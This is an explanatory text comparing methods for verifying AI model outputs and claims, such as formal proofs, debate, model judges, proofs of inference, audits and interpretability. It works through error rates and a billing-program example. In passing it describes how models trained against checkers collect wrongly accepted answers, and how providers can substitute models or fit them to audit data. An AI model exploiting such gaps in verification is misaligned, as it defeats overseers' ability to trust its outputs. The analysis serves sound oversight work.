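| Approach | Claim certified | Access needed | Who or what is trusted | Prover's cost | Verifier's cost | Error bound | Specified beforehand |
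|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-proving model or formal proof | This answer is correct | Queries | The verifier program | Training, plus a proof for each answer | Five arithmetic operations for a GCD | Worst case (0 for the GCD verifier) | What counts as correct |
| Proof for a robust oracle computation | This result follows from the expert's judgements | Queries to the model and the expert | The expert and, in some versions, cryptography | About 60 times a direct run in one test | About 270 questions for ε = 5% and an error near one in a million | Worst case or computational | Which questions to ask and how to combine the answers |
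| Debate | The same | Queries to two models and the expert | The expert and one honest debater | Running the computation and predicting the expert | One question to the expert | Worst case, if one debater is honest | The same |
| Tests, trained verifiers, model judges | This output passed the check | Outputs | The tests or the judge | Little or none | A test run or a few model calls | None (5% to 65% of wrong answers accepted in one study) | Test cases or instructions |
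| Proof of inference | The stated model produced this output | The proof and a published commitment | Cryptography | 41 to 94 times ordinary inference | About 20 seconds on one CPU core | Computational (2^−103 for *Sable*) | Weights and arithmetic |
| Random-path check | The provider did not simply run another model | Parts of the trace and weights | Cryptography and trace separation | 5.8 ms for a 7-billion-parameter model | 12 ms | Statistical | Weights |
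| Hardware attestation | Approved software produced this output | A signed reply | The chip's maker | 1.05 to 2.13 times ordinary inference | Milliseconds | None | Approved software and weights |
| Audit with the owner's help | An average is close to the claimed value | Queries and fresh cases | The auditor's graders and data | About 1/g² gradings | About 1/g gradings and 1/g² cases | Statistical | Criterion, population and tolerances |
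| Network verification | Every input in a region gives a safe output | Weights | The verification tool | None | Exponential time at worst | Worst case (0 if the tool has no bugs) | The region and the unsafe outputs |
| Compact proof | Accuracy is at least b | Weights | The theorem and its program | People write the proof by hand | 2^25 operations to prove 95.3% for a tiny model | Worst case (0) | The task and all its inputs |
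| Interpretability, reading the model's reasoning | None, but it gives evidence of how the model works | Weights or written reasoning | The investigator | None | Researchers' time | None | Nothing |

An error of 5% means something different for each approach. An interactive proof with that error accepts any given false answer with probability at most 5%. An audit with that error accepts a false claim about the model's average performance with probability at most 5%, but the model may give many wrong answers even when the claim is true. A judge with a measured error of 5% accepted one in twenty wrong answers in the sample used to test it, and might accept all the wrong answers of another model. A compact proof of 95% accuracy has no probability of error, but the model may still be wrong on 5% of inputs.

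The overheads are also hard to compare because they depend on the size of the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) measured a tiny statistical model that takes 4.7 microseconds to run. Proving one run took 594 milliseconds, over 100,000 times as long, probably because every proof has a fixed overhead that is large relative to such a small computation. Proving even one request in a thousand would multiply the average computing time per request by more than 100. The paper's figures for hardware attestation, used in the table, come from earlier tests on two old image classifiers, and part of that overhead reflects memory limits that newer chips have largely removed. The paper recommends full proofs for occasional audits, where someone may need to check the evidence months later, and sampling or trusted hardware for continuous traffic.

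### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model makes N independent wrong attempts at a question, and each passes the verifier with probability s. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N. For s = 0.001 and 1,000 attempts, this is about 63%. For s = 2^−40 and a million attempts, it is about one in a million.

A model trained against a checker can easily make millions of attempts. If five million of them are wrong, a checker with s = 0.001 rewards about 5,000 wrong answers. With s = 2^−40, the chance that it rewards even one is about 1 in 220,000. If 0.001 is only the average rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers, that rate can also rise during training, whereas a proven soundness error can't.

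Users face the same problem when they sample many answers and keep one that passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this case. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, τ the probability that the checker accepts a right answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The checker accepts an attempt with probability A = τp + f(1 − p). If the user picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of ending up with a right one after N attempts is

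(τp/A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N).

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. For p = 10%, τ = 95% and f = 5%, the formula gives:

| Attempts | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
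| 10 | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| 50 | 68% | 32% | 0.05% |

Retrying raises the user's chance of getting a right answer, but also of getting a wrong one that the checker accepts. The success rate can't exceed 68%, however many attempts the user makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already pointed out that any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers imposes such a ceiling.

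The rate f also depends on the model. Iyengar used a more thorough set of tests to measure how often wrong programs pass the original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the better a model was at the tasks, the more often its wrong programs passed. These models are all old, but the trend suggests that developers should measure f again whenever they change the model.

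Scores from reward models showed a similar pattern. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each answering model so that 90% of its right answers passed, an adjustment that isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests.

### Base rates

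How far a user should trust an accepted answer depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, accepted right answers make up 85.5% of all answers and accepted wrong ones make up 0.5%, so about 0.6% of accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 10% of the time, those shares are 9.5% and 4.5%, so about 32% of accepted answers are wrong.

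The next table shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong for three different checkers, each of which accepts 95% of right answers:

| Model is right | f = 5% | f = 0.1% | f = 2^−20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 10% of the time | 32% | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 1% of the time | 84% | 9% | 0.01% |

A checker that works well on routine questions can therefore be almost useless on questions near the limit of the model's ability, where users need it most. Making the soundness error very small largely removes this problem.

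The number of attempts a model needs is a clue to how hard the question was. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people re-examine mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They judged 28% false when a solution had passed within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. A language model given the same task flagged only 7% to 13% as false. The solutions that pass only after many attempts are therefore the most likely to be wrong, but developers often train models on them because they show the model how to do something it usually can't.

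### The price of a smaller error

Lowering the error of an interactive proof takes little work. Going from twenty rounds to forty, with an error of 1/2 in each, doubles the work and makes the error about a million times smaller.

An audit has two numbers to improve. One is the probability that it reaches the wrong verdict, and lowering this is also fairly cheap. The number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the target, so going from 5% to one in a million takes about four times as many. The other is the tolerance gap g. Narrowing it is expensive, as the following figures show (constants omitted, ten minutes per grading):

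| Gap g | Fresh cases, all graded by the owner | Graded by the auditor | Auditor's grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 17 hours |
| 0.5% | 40,000 | 200 | 33 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 167 hours |

If the auditor and the owner may grade 0.2% of cases differently, no amount of checking can detect a gap of 0.4% or less.

The difference arises because a false claim fails each round of an interactive proof with a fixed probability, however slightly false it is, while an audit has to estimate a quantity such as accuracy. A model with 79% accuracy behaves almost exactly like one with 80%.

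### A billing program

An electricity supplier with a million customers asks a model to write its billing program. Customers pay 20 cents a unit for the first 100 units in a month and 30 cents for each further unit. Some households get a discount, and everyone pays tax. The supplier also uses a model to sort 10,000 letters from customers who ask to pay late because of hardship. Suppose five things have gone wrong:

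- A boundary error: customers who use exactly 100 units pay 30 cents for every unit, so they are charged $30 instead of $20. This affects one bill in 500.
- A missing meter: customers with two meters get a bill for only one.
- A wrong tax rule: the supplier's written request tells the model to apply tax before the discount, but the law requires it afterwards. The program follows the request.
- A substitute model: the provider used a cheaper model than the one the supplier paid for.
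- Misread letters: the model has sorted some of the hardship letters wrongly.

Unit tests on twenty random bills have only a 4% chance of finding the boundary error. A test at exactly 100 units always finds it, but someone has to think of it. If a model writes the tests from the same request, they will count the wrong tax as correct. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming tasks that rest on a false premise, using model-written tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. On one benchmark, going from 5 tests to 30 barely changed how often this method picked a wrong program when a right one was available. On another it helped slightly. The paper concludes that the main problem was contaminated tests rather than too few tests. A model judge that sees only the request would probably miss the wrong tax rule too.

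A formal proof that the program follows the tariff for every possible reading rules out the boundary error. The proof doesn't rule out the wrong tax rule if someone copied that rule from the request into the specification. It exposes the missing meter only if the specification requires every meter to appear on exactly one bill, because "Every bill is correct for the meter it lists" is true even if some meters have no bill.

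Checking only the proposed answers doesn't reveal whether any are missing, a general limitation described in *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026). When Bob substitutes 42 into x² − 40x − 84 = 0, he confirms that it is a root but doesn't learn that −2 is another.

For such a simple tariff, the specification is already a program that calculates bills, so the supplier could just run it. A proof is more useful when finding an answer is much harder than stating what a good one looks like. Suppose the model also writes a program that schedules engineers' visits. Finding a workable schedule may take a long search, but a few lines of code can check that the schedule includes every visit and never sends an engineer to two places at once. The supplier can run this check on each day's schedule without proving anything about the program. Checking that no cheaper schedule exists is harder.

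A proof of inference would expose the substitute model but none of the other faults, since the advertised model could have made the same mistakes. It costs only a few cents here for a reply of several thousand tokens, because the model writes the program once and the supplier runs it for years. But *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* warns that such a proof covers the model the provider committed to, not the service that is running. The supplier also has to check that its billing server runs the file the model wrote.

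For the letters, correctness depends on the judgement of the supplier's staff. If they read 270 random letters and agree with the model on all of them, they can be confident that it misread fewer than 5% of all the letters. An oracle protocol would need about the same number of readings, so it helps only if the supplier feeds the judgements into a longer computation. If the model misread only one family's letter, neither method is likely to find it. A debate could find it with one question to the staff, if an honest opponent pointed it out.

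An audit can find the wrong tax rule, as long as the auditor compares bills with the law and not with the supplier's request. If 10% of households get the discount, a random sample of 30 bills has about a 96% chance of including at least one from those households. The boundary error overcharges 2,000 customers by a total of $20,000 a month, and finding it with 95% probability takes about 1,500 bills. An audit that certifies only that 99% of bills are right would allow this error. To find the missing meters, the auditor has to sample from the list of meters, because a sample of bills contains only meters that the program billed.

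Network verification and compact proofs don't apply to the billing program, which is ordinary code, and the model that wrote it is far too large for them. If the supplier used a small neural network to estimate missing readings, a verifier might prove that no estimate exceeds a set limit. Someone who reads the large model's written reasoning might notice an assumption of one meter per customer and could write a test of it. If the reasoning doesn't mention meters, the reader learns little.

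### Combining the approaches

When a conclusion depends on several claims, their chances of error add up. Suppose an audit on generated cases certifies that a model's accuracy is within two percentage points of the claimed rate, with a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. Suppose also that accuracy on generated cases differs from accuracy on real ones by at most one percentage point, and that every reply comes with a proof of inference whose error is 2^−103. The customer can then conclude that the model answering has an accuracy on real cases within three points of the claimed rate. If that conclusion is false, the chance that the checks still accept is at most slightly over 5%. Almost all of this error comes from the audit, so a stronger proof of inference would add almost nothing.

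Someone who relies on many audits at once has to make each one stricter. For a total error of 5% across 100 audits, Couteau and colleagues would divide the error equally, allowing 0.05% per audit. Each audit then needs only a little more than twice as many cases.

Error rates combine differently when two checks test the same claim and an answer has to pass both. If two judges each accept 5% of wrong answers, 0.25% of wrong answers pass both when their mistakes are independent, but 5% still pass when both judges accept the same ones. Requiring both judges to accept can also reject more right answers, up to 10% if each judge rejects 5%. With interactive proofs, the soundness errors do multiply, as long as the verifier uses fresh randomness for each proof.

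Language-model judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six judges. Taking a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. If the mistakes had been independent, the majority would have accepted more than 99.9% of right answers. Majority voting worked better on graduate-level science questions, where it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Iyengar therefore recommends testing a combination of judges on a small labelled sample before deciding how many calls to pay for.

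Checks of different kinds are less likely to fail together. In the billing example, a formal proof rules out programming errors that affect very few customers, and an audit of bills against the law finds mistakes in the specification that affect many. Using both costs the supplier much less than auditing every bill.

A combination of checks still depends on any assumption that none of them tests. When an audit and a proof of inference together certify the model behind a service, the critical assumption is that the owner couldn't fit the model to the audit data. The attacks by Luck and colleagues showed that a valid certificate means little if this assumption fails. For a robust oracle computation, the critical assumptions are that the expert is right and that a few wrong answers can't change the result.

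The supplier's remaining risk is a mistake in the specification that affects few bills. Suppose the specification leaves out a legal rule for customers who move house on the last day of a month, which affects one bill in 10,000. The formal proof would still succeed, and an audit of 1,500 random bills would have only a 14% chance of including an affected customer. The supplier's best protection is to have someone who knows the law read the specification.
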